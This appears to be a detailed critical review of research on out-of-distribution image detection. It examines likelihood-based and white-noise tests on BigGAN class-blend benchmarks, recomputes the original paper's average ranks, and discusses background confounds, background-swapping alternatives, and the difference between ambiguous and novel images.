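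If the inliers and outliers were swapped, the detector would be fitted to different images, so an AUROC of 0.6 would not simply become 0.4. For example, in Bomatter and colleagues' tests on photographs, their model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, and 0.980 with the two swapped.

The main text's arrangement is also the less natural one. A deployed detector learns ordinary objects and should flag strange ones. Here the model learns from 160,000 hybrids of a bus and a vending machine, and the images it should flag as unfamiliar are ordinary buses and ordinary vending machines. This is acceptable for measuring whether a score responds to the kind of object, since the two sets of images only need to differ in kind. But it makes the results harder to apply to a detector trained on ordinary photographs.

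### Three tests based on likelihood

Wang and colleagues applied four outlier tests to each benchmark. Three of the tests use the likelihood that a fitted model assigns to an image. In the formulas below, a higher score means the image is more likely to be an outlier.

| Test | Outlier score |
|---|---|
| One-sided likelihood | −log p(x) |
| Two-sided likelihood | distance of log p(x) from the inlier median |
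| Likelihood ratio | log p_generic(x) − log p(x) |
| White noise | Box-Pierce statistic of the prediction errors |

The one-sided test flags images with a low likelihood, and the two-sided test also flags images with an unusually high one. The likelihood ratio is the complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues, where p_generic stands for a general-purpose image compressor such as PNG.

### The white noise test

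Wang and colleagues proposed the remaining test themselves, starting from the typicality idea of Nalisnick and colleagues. Typicality is easy to check for a Gaussian with independent entries, because the squared length of a sample is almost always close to its expected value. Using the same check on photographs would require transforming every inlier into a list of independent numbers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that available models and datasets are not good enough for that. They therefore require only that the transformed numbers be white noise, meaning uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one.

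A model that predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones supplies such a transformation. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the prediction error at position t is

R_t = ( x_t − E[ x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1} ] ) / s_t

where s_t is the standard deviation of the unscaled error across inliers. If the model is perfect and the image is an inlier, these errors are uncorrelated. To see why, take an earlier error R_s. It is fixed once the pixels before t are known, and given those pixels R_t has a mean of zero, so the product R_s · R_t also averages zero.

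On an unfamiliar image the predictions should be worse in a structured way, leaving traces of the object in the errors. Wang and colleagues show examples in which the outline of a face is easier to make out in the errors of a model trained on CIFAR-10 than in those of a model trained on faces. Neighbouring errors are then correlated, and a classical statistic from the study of time series, due to Box and Pierce, measures how strongly:

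ρ_l = (1/(d − l)) · Σ R_t · R_{t+l}, summed over t from 1 to d − l

Q = d · Σ ρ_l², summed over the chosen lags l

Here d is 3,072, and ρ_l is the correlation between errors that lie l positions apart. A larger Q marks a more likely outlier.

Wang and colleagues use only lags that are multiples of 96, up to a limit of 1,200. Each image has three colour values per pixel and 32 pixels per row, so a lag of 96 compares a colour value with the same colour value in the pixel directly below. The resulting twelve lags cover vertical distances of up to twelve rows. This choice matters a good deal. For pure noise, Q averages about 12 with a standard deviation of about 5. Suppose that the errors of an outlier have a correlation of 0.1 at one of these lags and none elsewhere. That correlation adds 3,072 × 0.1², or about 31, which puts the image's score well above those of the inliers. If Q included all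 1,200 lags, noise alone would average 1,200 with a standard deviation of about 49, and an extra 31 would be hard to notice. However, the restriction assumes that what the model fails to predict in outliers has vertical structure.

The test can also catch outliers that a check on length misses. Wang and colleagues construct a sequence whose first two numbers are a random point on a circle of radius √2 and whose later numbers repeat those two forever. The average of the squares is exactly 1, as it should be for noise, so the sequence passes a check on length. But every number equals the one two places before it, so the correlation at lag 2 is obvious. The test also needs only the predicted mean of each pixel value, while the likelihood requires the whole predicted distribution, which is harder to get right.

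### The models

Wang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, on the generated images for 80 epochs with its usual CIFAR-10 settings. They also trained two variational autoencoders (VAEs) on these images. A VAE compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and reconstructs the image from it. The two VAEs have latent codes of 64 and 512 numbers.

A VAE does not predict pixels in order, so the white noise test needs extra steps. Wang and colleagues subtract the reconstruction from the image, fit a linear model that predicts each remaining value from the earlier ones, and apply the Box-Pierce statistic to that model's errors. For the likelihood tests, they use the VAE's training objective, which is a lower bound on the likelihood. A tighter bound gave very similar results.

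On the usual pairs of photograph datasets, the white noise test had the best average rank with all three models. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the one-sided likelihood test had an AUROC of 0.16 and the white noise test 0.83. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the likelihood test is at fault, and not necessarily the model. However, a linear model also did well on these pairs, which suggested that the tests were responding mostly to low-level differences. Wang and colleagues designed the new benchmarks to find out how well the tests work without such differences.

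### Results on photographs and on generated images

As an intermediate step, Wang and colleagues made a benchmark of photographs with CIFAR-10 as inliers and part of CIFAR-100 as outliers. Both datasets come from a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, so their images were gathered in a similar way. Because CIFAR-10 consists of vehicles and animals, they removed the 11 of CIFAR-100's 20 groups that contain vehicles or animals other than insects. The remaining groups include flowers, furniture, insects and trees. The table compares the AUROCs on this benchmark with those on the generated images.

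| Model and test | CIFAR photographs | Sea snake / electric ray | Bus / vending machine | Elephant / magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, one-sided likelihood | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| PixelCNN++, two-sided likelihood | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| PixelCNN++, likelihood ratio | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| PixelCNN++, white noise | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| VAE-64, one-sided likelihood | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
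| VAE-64, two-sided likelihood | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| VAE-64, likelihood ratio | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| VAE-64, white noise | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| VAE-512, one-sided likelihood | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| VAE-512, two-sided likelihood | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| VAE-512, likelihood ratio | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| VAE-512, white noise | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

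On the CIFAR photographs, only the white noise test with a VAE reached 0.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that VAEs can tell apart distributions with clearly different semantics, even when the models assign those distributions similar likelihoods. The result is fairly good evidence against the view that deep generative models capture only texture. It is not conclusive, because forests and furniture differ from dogs and trucks in colour and layout as well as semantics.

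With the 64-number VAE, the white noise test's score fell from 0.84 on the photographs to 0.66, 0.74 and 0.76 on the generated images. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the smaller semantic difference, since a blend shares features with both of its classes. That is plausible, but fewer low-level differences would have the same effect.

Neither explanation fits the one-sided likelihood, whose AUROC is higher on the generated images than on the photographs in all nine comparisons. For the 64-number VAE, it rises from 0.51 to as much as 0.85. If the generated benchmarks were a harder version of the CIFAR one, with every difference reduced, this test should have become worse, as the white noise test did. On photographs, the likelihood mostly follows smoothness, contrast and complexity. Its success here suggests that blends and ordinary BigGAN images may differ in those respects too.

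On bus/vending machine with PixelCNN++, the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while the plain likelihood had 0.61. Wang and colleagues plotted the underlying distributions and found that the outliers were slightly more complex than the inliers, as measured by the compressor. The ratio's correction is meant for outliers that are simpler than the inliers. It raises the scores of simple images and lowers those of complex ones, so here it moved the outliers' scores towards those of the inliers. The ratio was also worse than the plain likelihood for both VAEs on this pair, by 0.19 and 0.12. On elephant/magpie, it improved the results for both VAEs and reached an AUROC of 0.93, the highest in the table.

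The test sets are large enough to keep the sampling error of each AUROC below about 0.01. But Wang and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, so small gaps between tests may disappear with retraining.

### An error in the average ranks

In the main text, Wang and colleagues summarize the results on generated images as average ranks, where 1 is the best of the four tests. For PixelCNN++, the printed averages do not match the AUROCs in the appendix. The table below gives averages recomputed from the AUROCs, with tied tests assigned the mean of the ranks they share.

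| Test with PixelCNN++ | Sea snake / electric ray | Bus / vending machine | Elephant / magpie | Printed average | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided likelihood | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Two-sided likelihood | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| White noise | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |

The printed figures match the averages of only two benchmarks, sea snake/electric ray and bus/vending machine. The printed ranks for the other models cover all three, so this row probably omits elephant/magpie by mistake.

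The mistake works against Wang and colleagues' own white noise test. For PixelCNN++, the published ranking puts the test level with the one-sided likelihood in first place, but over all three benchmarks the test comes first. Wang and colleagues comment that the one-sided likelihood does much better on the generated images and that the white noise test no longer consistently beats the others. That comment therefore rests mainly on the VAEs, where it holds. With the 64-number VAE, the one-sided likelihood has an average rank of 1.67, against 2.33 for the white noise test. With the 512-number VAE, the one-sided likelihood and the ratio both average 2.0, and the white noise test again averages 2.33.

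Ranks also exaggerate small differences. On elephant/magpie with PixelCNN++, the three likelihood-based tests all score 0.56 or 0.57, yet one ranks last and the other two share second place. Averaging the AUROCs instead, over the three models and three benchmarks, gives 0.69 for both the one-sided likelihood and the white noise test, 0.67 for the ratio and 0.63 for the two-sided test. The white noise test's AUROC varies least, from 0.59 to 0.76, while the ratio's ranges from 0.48 to 0.93.

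### No test wins everywhere

Wang and colleagues conclude that a universally effective test is hard to design, and that it may be best to develop tests for a particular problem, using prior knowledge of the expected outliers. This conclusion still holds under the corrected ranks. Across the nine combinations of deep model and generated benchmark, the likelihood ratio is best four times, the white noise test three times and the one-sided likelihood twice.

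Their further experiments on photographs are consistent with these results. The background-model ratio of Ren and colleagues, run with a smaller PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, scored at least 0.79 on nine of ten generic outlier sets, but 0.04 on images of constant colour and 0.45 on the CIFAR-100 subset.

The outcome may depend as much on the model as on the outliers. With celebrity faces as inliers and PixelCNN++ as the model, Wang and colleagues found the compressor-based ratio almost perfect, at 0.99 against CIFAR-10 and 1.00 against SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to a continuous normalising flow, a newer model that gradually turns an image back into noise, and got 0.224 and 0.077 on the same two pairs. Both studies shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels. The cause of the reversal is unclear, but the results suggest that the ratio's behaviour on one model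 may not carry over to another.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that every test does no better than chance against some outlier distributions, even with perfect knowledge of the inliers. This is because a test reduces each image to one number, and that number can be distributed identically under very different image distributions. In their example, the inliers form a Gaussian cloud in the plane, where the density depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Moving every point onto the diagonal without changing that distance turns the cloud into a line but leaves the distribution of densities unchanged, so no test based on the likelihood alone, one-sided or two-sided, can tell the two apart.

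The theorem concerns all conceivable outliers, many of which nobody will ever meet, so it doesn't rule out a test that works on every kind of image people care about. The benchmarks of Wang and colleagues are more practical evidence on whether such a test exists, because their outliers at least show recognisable things. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing tests is useful only once researchers have agreed on the family of outliers. New kinds of object against similar backgrounds would be such a family, but three hand-picked pairs of classes are a small sample of it.

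Wang and colleagues don't recommend semantic benchmarks for every purpose. In medicine, for example, low-level differences between X-ray images from different hospitals can cause a diagnostic model to make errors, so a detector that flags those differences is useful.

### Reception

The four published NeurIPS reviews of Wang and colleagues were mostly about the white noise test. One reviewer wrote that introducing the new benchmarks "extends and corrects shortcomings of the current testbed for OOD detection", and another welcomed an evaluation that minimises differences in background. A third asked for sample sizes and confidence intervals in the main table of results on photographs, and asked how much the findings depend on the choice of autoregressive model. The choice of model seems to matter a lot on the generated benchmarks, since the likelihood ratio scores 0.56 on elephant/magpie with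 PixelCNN++ and 0.93 with the smaller VAE.

No reviewer mentioned the contradiction about which side holds the inliers, or asked whether BigGAN might leave different traces in blends than in ordinary samples. The meta-reviewer called Wang and colleagues' paper borderline, leaned towards acceptance because of the test, and did not discuss the benchmarks.

Other researchers appear to have made little or no use of the benchmarks. Later papers still cite the work, including *ADBench* (2022), a comparison of anomaly detectors, and *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024). Zhang and colleagues discuss it at length, but they focus on the typicality argument and the white noise test rather than the benchmarks. They suspect that the test succeeds because it happens to compensate for errors in the fitted model, not because of typicality.

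The detector of Bomatter and colleagues closely resembles the white noise test. It maps an image back to noise and checks whether the resulting numbers are normally distributed and uncorrelated. Bomatter and colleagues evaluated it on pairs of datasets drawn from CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity faces, the kind of pairs that Wang and colleagues had found too easy six years earlier. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, where its AUROC averaged 0.85. The corrupted images show the same objects as the originals, so that score measures how well the detector picks up low-level changes.

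## What the design holds constant and what still differs

Wang and colleagues explain in a few lines why their generated benchmarks should test semantics. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The same generator makes the inliers and the outliers, so both sets come from one image-making process.
2. A blend inherits its background from both endpoint classes, the two ordinary classes that it mixes.
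3. Wang and colleagues picked each pair of classes for similar backgrounds, which removes most of the background difference that is left.
4. A detector that still separates the two sets must therefore be using semantics.

Wang and colleagues claim only that generated images "further reduce" differences in background and texture. The last step needs more than a reduction, because most AUROCs on these benchmarks lie between 0.55 and 0.85, and a small confound can produce a score at the lower end of that range.

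### Gains over photographs

Two photograph datasets usually differ in cameras, image compression and the way somebody searched for the pictures. Two sets of BigGAN images have no such mismatch between collections. The class vector also fixes the intended class of every image, so no annotator can mislabel an inlier as an outlier, as happened with more than half of the Places images. (Whether the image shows what the class vector asked for is another matter.)

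BigGAN can also generate an unlimited number of images. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. With one class as inliers and another as outliers, an AUROC of 0.65 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.11, wider than many of the gaps between tests. With tens of thousands of generated images, the interval shrinks to about ±0.01. However, more samples reduce only random error. BigGAN learned each class from at most 1,300 photographs, and any bias from that training affects all 200,000 generated images.

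The most attractive gain is one that Wang and colleagues did not use. A blend can mix its classes in any proportion λ:

c = (1 − λ) cᵢ + λ cⱼ

At λ = 0 the "blends" are ordinary images of class i, so every detector must have an AUROC of 0.5 against that class, which gives the benchmark a built-in check. As λ grows, the blends move away from class i, and a researcher could plot each detector's AUROC against λ. If a deep model's curve rose well before that of a simple pixel statistic, that would be decent evidence that the deep model responds to something other than low-level differences. Wang and colleagues report results only for λ = 0.5.

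Varying λ also changes the strength of the class signal, and a detector might respond to that change. If the two class embeddings are orthogonal and equally long, the blended embedding is √((1 − λ)² + λ²) times as long as either one, or 0.79 times at λ = 0.25 and 0.71 times at λ = 0.5.

### Differences the generator learns from photographs

Using one generator removes differences between datasets, but not differences between classes within a dataset. BigGAN learned each ImageNet class from the photographs under that label, including whatever was typical of them. If people mostly photograph vending machines indoors with a flash, the generated vending machines will tend to have flat lighting and indoor walls.

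Drawing inliers and outliers from a single photograph collection controls roughly the same things as drawing them from a shared generator. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes ImageNet-X, which divides ImageNet's own labels into inliers and outliers because separate datasets may introduce unintended covariate shift. It uses the WordNet hierarchy of word meanings to place closely related labels on opposite sides of the split. ImageNet-OOD follows the same principle. Any further control in the GAN benchmarks therefore has to come from the blending or from the choice of class pairs.

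Framing can still differ in either case. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident that it was an ostrich. The ViM detector had rated the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD before the zoom, but only 61.6% afterwards. This is a single photograph, but it shows that a detector can respond to an object's size even when the classifier easily recognises the object. Wang and colleagues crop inliers and outliers identically, but this does not make a magpie fill as much of the frame as an elephant, and we still don't know how large a mixture of the two will be.

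The shared generator may also leave different traces in blends than in ordinary samples. This possibility needs separate evidence, and a later section discusses it.

### What blending does to the background

The second step of the argument is plausible when the two classes have similar backgrounds, since the class vector influences the whole picture. If sea snakes and electric rays are both usually shown in blue water, their blend very probably is too. When the backgrounds differ, though, a blend that inherits from both may have a background that matches neither class.

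Take one property of the background, such as its brightness, and suppose that it has mean mᵢ in class i, mean mⱼ in class j, and standard deviation s in each. Suppose also that the blends simply fall halfway, with the same standard deviation. The outliers come from both classes in equal numbers, so

blends: mean (mᵢ + mⱼ)/2, variance s²

outliers: mean (mᵢ + mⱼ)/2, variance s² + (mᵢ − mⱼ)²/4

The means are the same, but the outliers are more spread out. If the two classes differ in brightness by two standard deviations and the values are normally distributed, a detector that only measures the distance from the average brightness gets an AUROC of 0.64. A detector that adds up the squared distances for ten independent properties, each differing by one standard deviation, also gets about 0.64. Neither detector uses any information about objects. Because the generator is nonlinear, real blends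 may not fall halfway between the classes, but in that case the means could differ too.

Comparing the blends with one class at a time does not solve this. The spreads would then match, but the means would differ by half the gap between the classes. In this simple picture, blending halves the background difference, but it presumably also halves the semantic difference, since the same class vector controls both. Nothing in the design makes the background difference shrink faster than the semantic one, so the ratio of confound to signal stays about the same.

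That leaves the choice of pairs to do most of the work.

### Pairs chosen by eye

Wang and colleagues do not give a measure of background similarity or list the pairs they rejected, so other researchers cannot check their choice or pick a fourth pair by the same rule.

Judging by eye also relies on different properties from those the detectors use. A person notices that two pictures both show water, while a likelihood depends on the variance of the pixel values and on how well each pixel predicts the next. The difference in variance that Nalisnick and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 and SVHN would be hard to see in a handful of images, and pictures of two kinds of water can easily differ by as much.

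ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, of which Wang and colleagues used three. Three pairs can show that a test sometimes fails, but they give only a very rough idea of how well it does on average. Hand-picked pairs also do not represent the rest.

To measure background similarity, one could remove the objects from images of both classes, train a classifier on the backgrounds alone, and keep the pairs of classes on which it does little better than guessing. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, trained this kind of classifier on photographs of nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, vehicles and insects. With the object blacked out or covered by a strip of background, the models were still right about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds in ImageNet usually help identify the class, so a quick look at the images isn't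 enough to establish that a pair is well matched.

### The linear model as a check

Wang and colleagues had a diagnostic of their own that bears on all of this. It was the reason they built new benchmarks in the first place. The model predicts each of an image's 3,072 values as a weighted sum of the values before it:

Wₜ = xₜ − Σ aₜₛ xₛ, summed over all s < t

The weights come from the covariance matrix of the inliers, and after scaling, the errors Wₜ are uncorrelated and have variance one on inliers. This amounts to fitting one multivariate Gaussian to the raw pixels. The Gaussian captures average colours, contrast and the correlation between pairs of pixels, but it cannot represent an object that appears in different places and poses. If this model separates two sets of images, a detector can separate them without recognising objects.

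The table gives all of its AUROCs. Wang and colleagues ran no likelihood ratio for this model.

| Inliers / outliers | One-sided likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / celebrity faces | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Celebrity faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Celebrity faces / SVHN | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet / CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
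| TinyImageNet / SVHN | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 / part of CIFAR-100 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| BigGAN: sea snake / electric ray | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| BigGAN: bus / vending machine | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| BigGAN: elephant / magpie | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On the six standard pairs, the linear white noise test scored from 0.67 to 0.99. The same model's one-sided likelihood reproduced the likelihood paradox, with an AUROC of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so the paradox does not require a deep network.

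Wang and colleagues' reasoning for distrusting the standard pairs also counts against their generated benchmarks, which, judged by the linear model's scores, leak more low-level information than the natural CIFAR pair they were meant to improve on. The model's best score was 0.60 on the CIFAR photographs and 0.64, 0.76 and 0.67 on the BigGAN pairs. Eight of the nine individual BigGAN results were higher than the corresponding CIFAR result, though one of those differences (0.61 against 0.60) is within the sampling error.

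Wang and colleagues do not discuss this, and the average ranks in their main text cannot show it because they compare tests only within a single model. The best AUROCs of PixelCNN++ on the three pairs average 0.69, the same as the linear model's. The best VAE result beats the linear model by 0.05 on the first two pairs and by 0.26 on elephant/magpie. Even the 0.26 margin is hard to attribute to semantics, because the VAE's score of 0.93 comes from the likelihood ratio, which includes compressed file size, a low-level property that a Gaussian may miss.

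A Gaussian fitted to pixels also picks up coarse layout. Buses are wide and vending machines are tall, and both usually stand near the middle of the frame, so part of the 0.76 may reflect the objects' outlines rather than texture or background. The diagnostic can also miss low-level differences, because the model is fitted only to inliers and the tests reduce its output to one number. A simple classifier trained on examples from both sides could find differences that these three tests miss, so a score of 0.60 doesn't prove that the CIFAR pair is free of them.

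### One blend against ten classes

The comparison with CIFAR does not hold constant the variety of the inliers or the number of training images. CIFAR-10's ten classes appear against all sorts of backgrounds, so a Gaussian fitted to them has to be broad, and most other photographs fall inside it. A BigGAN benchmark's inliers are all one kind of blend, so the fit can be much tighter, and almost anything else will look unusual. The linear model also trained on 160,000 generated images but only 50,000 CIFAR photographs. It has to estimate about 4.7 million covariance matrix entries, so the larger set probably helped.

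Experiments with a single class of photographs as inliers give this reply some support. *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection* (2020) collects published AUROCs for detectors that learn one CIFAR-10 class and must flag the other nine. Kernel density estimation, a classical method that scores an image by its closeness to the training examples, averaged 0.61, with 0.76 for frogs and 0.73 for deer but 0.50 for cats and dogs. The linear model's scores on the BigGAN pairs fall within that range, so a narrow set of inliers could account for them.

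But outliers can be hard to detect even when the inliers are a single narrow class. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) used photographs of cats as inliers and dogs as outliers, and the reverse. Their detector, which learns to recognise how an image has been shifted or rotated, improved on the AUROC of the best competing method by 67%. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, no competing method scored above 0.60. These methods included a classical detector working on raw pixels, whose settings Golan and El-Yaniv had tuned with knowledge of the answers. Evidently, some pairs of photograph classes have little low-level leakage.

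Two more comparisons would answer the question better than CIFAR can. The first is to fit the linear model to photographs of one class in each pair, say sea snakes, and test it on photographs of the other, say electric rays, with the same cropping and resizing. The second is to do the same with ordinary BigGAN images of the two classes. Comparing the two results would show what the generator adds or removes, and comparing the second with the existing scores would show the effect of blending. All three need equal numbers of training images. Each class has at most 1,300 photographs, which is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix over 3,072 values, so the model would have to be simplified, for instance by shrinking the images further.

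Wang and colleagues ran a useful control on the standard datasets, checking whether their tests could distinguish training images from unseen images of the same dataset. The AUROCs were between 0.42 and 0.53, where 0.5 would be ideal. They report no such figures for the BigGAN sets. Several BigGAN scores are 0.57 or 0.58, so an error as large as the largest in the control would matter.

### Cutting out and replacing backgrounds

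Setting the background by hand controls it more directly. Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In their Mixed-Rand set, the new background comes from an image of a random group, so it carries no information about the label. In Mixed-Same, it comes from another image of the same group as the object.

The second set is needed as a control. A standard classifier trained on ImageNet (a ResNet-50) labelled 96.2% of the original images correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Of the 20 points lost between the originals and Mixed-Rand, 14 are lost even with a background of the right kind, presumably because of rough edges, mismatched lighting and errors in the cut-out. Only the remaining 6 points measure the effect of the misleading background.

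Pasting can leak information in subtler ways. A model trained on objects against black backgrounds correctly classified about 23% of images that showed only backgrounds, twice the chance rate. The size of the hole left by the object is a clue to its class. Xiao and colleagues also avoided using neural networks to fill such holes, because a network might have learned to fill a hole on a flower with an insect.

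These experiments test classification, but the approach also applies to outlier detection, where the background has a large effect. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. In the training set, 70% of the birds were on the matching kind of scene. The outliers were either land and water scenes without the birds or unrelated images such as house numbers. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, accepted 0.8% of the unrelated images and 69.4% of the scenes at the usual threshold (FPR@95). The classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

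The result is stronger evidence because the inliers had pasted objects and the scenes did not, which should have made the scenes easier to detect. However, a scene without a bird is not quite the same test as a scene with a new kind of object. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the idea to outliers that share several incidental features with the inliers, such as the background and the objects that usually accompany the class.

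*BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test for new objects. It uses photographs from COCO, in which annotators have outlined every object, with 12 classes as inliers and 6 as outliers. A classifier trained on the original photographs had an AUROC of 0.672, and one trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds had 0.695 on the same test. When the inlier test objects were also pasted onto random backgrounds, the second classifier's AUROC rose to 0.836. However, the outliers in that test had not been cut and pasted, so the classifier may have recognised the editing from its training images. When the backgrounds of both inliers and outliers were greyed out, the first classifier scored 0.647 and the second 0.810. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that training on random backgrounds helps the network attend to the object.

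### Separate controls inside the generator

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, brought this kind of control into BigGAN itself. They started from three copies of BigGAN-deep, taken from the same software package that Wang and colleagues used, and trained one to produce the outline of an object, one its texture and one a background without an object. Each copy takes its own class label. A fixed formula then combines the outputs:

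image = m · f + (1 − m) · b

The mask m is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, f is the texture and b is the background. To keep the parts consistent, training also requires the combined image to match an ordinary BigGAN image when all three copies receive the same label and noise. After training, the copies can receive different labels, which gives images such as a mushroom with the texture of a barrel against the sea background of a grey whale.

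An outlier benchmark could give the background network the same label and noise for the inlier and the outlier, and change only the object's label. Every pixel outside the two masks would then be identical in both images, which no choice of class pairs can achieve. The benchmark would not need to mix class vectors, and its inliers could be ordinary-looking objects rather than hybrids.

Sauer and Geiger used the images to train classifiers, not to build such a benchmark. The drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 points, but mostly because accuracy on Mixed-Same fell by 2.8 points. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by only 1.2. The images have visible faults. For small objects, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture still contains a good deal of sky. Traces of the original object, such as a dog's snout, sometimes remain in the background. The Inception Score is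 130, compared with 203 for the unmodified BigGAN. A benchmark could tolerate some loss of realism if it affected both sides of the comparison equally, but the size of the mask would still differ between an elephant and a magpie.

Editing photographs now takes little effort. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used 287 roughly labelled images to train a small network to find the birds in Waterbirds. They then filled the holes left by the birds with a ready-made network and pasted the birds onto new backgrounds automatically. The quality of the filling made little difference, and even scrambled pixels often worked. A classifier trained on these images, which were made only from photographs of birds in their usual surroundings, was right 92% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 33%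 for ordinary training. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model instructed to ignore the background, was right 71% of the time.

Their procedure was meant to produce better training data, but it could also put known and unknown objects on the same pool of backgrounds. A benchmark built this way would still need a control for pasting like the one Xiao and colleagues used, with the known and unknown images edited in the same way. In 2020, generating blends avoided a lot of manual segmentation. It avoids much less now, and blending never let researchers control the background independently.

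## Whether a blend of two classes is semantically different from both

A benchmark made of blends tests for new kinds of object only if the blends show something other than the two classes they mix, even when the backgrounds match perfectly. Wang and colleagues say the semantic difference in their generated benchmarks is smaller than in the CIFAR one but still noticeable "in most cases", and they refer readers to a figure of sample images. They do not say what kind of difference they mean or what the images look like in the remaining cases.

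### Four things a blend could be

A class vector that is half one class and half another could produce at least four kinds of image. The table gives invented examples for two of the class pairs, along with the right response from a system that has learned the two ordinary classes.

| What the image shows | Elephant and magpie | Bus and vending machine | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of object | A heavy four-legged animal with a beak and black-and-white feathers | A cabinet on wheels that sells drinks | Reject the image |
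| An object that could be either | A dark shape on grass, too coarse to identify | A close-up of a lit glass panel | Accept the image and report both classes |
| Separate parts of both | A trunk at one edge and a long black tail at the other | A windscreen next to a rack of cans | Report both classes or ask a person |
| A failure | A grey smear with feathery patches | Coloured rectangles without an outline | Reject the image as invalid |

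An image seems unlikely to be ambiguous between an elephant and a magpie. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero, given everything the image shows. The paper notes that a vehicle could easily pass for either a pick-up or an SUV, but that an image ambiguous between an SUV and a bicycle is hard to imagine. Elephants and magpies differ at least as much. Buses and vending machines have more in common, since both are large boxes with glass fronts and bright panels, and a crop can remove the wheels. Shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels makes ambiguity more likely for both pairs, because it removes details that would distinguish the classes.

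The boundary between a new object and a combination of parts from two existing ones is unclear. A griffin has the head of an eagle and the body of a lion, yet people consider it a distinct creature. A bus that sells drinks is easier to accept as a new kind of object than an elephant with feathers, because someone could build such a bus.

Failed blends are a problem because a detector can recognise them without having learned what elephants look like. If 30% of the blends are failures, and a detector recognises those and guesses on the rest, its AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. For comparison, all the deep-model results on sea snake/electric ray are between 0.57 and 0.69.

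### Ambiguity and novelty

Weiss and colleagues use the example of a program that looks for cancer in ultrasound images to explain why the right response depends on the input. If the patient has a type of implant that is rare in the training data, the program should pass the image to an expert, whose label can also improve the next version. If the image is of a familiar kind but does not contain enough information to decide, the program should report a probability, which can help the patient decide about further tests. If the input is not an ultrasound image, the program should refuse to answer.

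Researchers usually describe the first two cases as two kinds of uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty caused by a lack of training data. It is high for an image unlike any the model has seen, and it falls once the model trains on such images. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not reduce it. For example, a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9 remains ambiguous no matter how many digits the model has seen.

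An ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, can separate the two. Entropy, written H, measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes, and

H(average prediction) = average of each network's H + disagreement between the networks

The average on the right measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two networks both give elephant and magpie 50% each. The average prediction and each network's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If instead one network is certain of elephant and the other is certain of magpie, the average prediction is still 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

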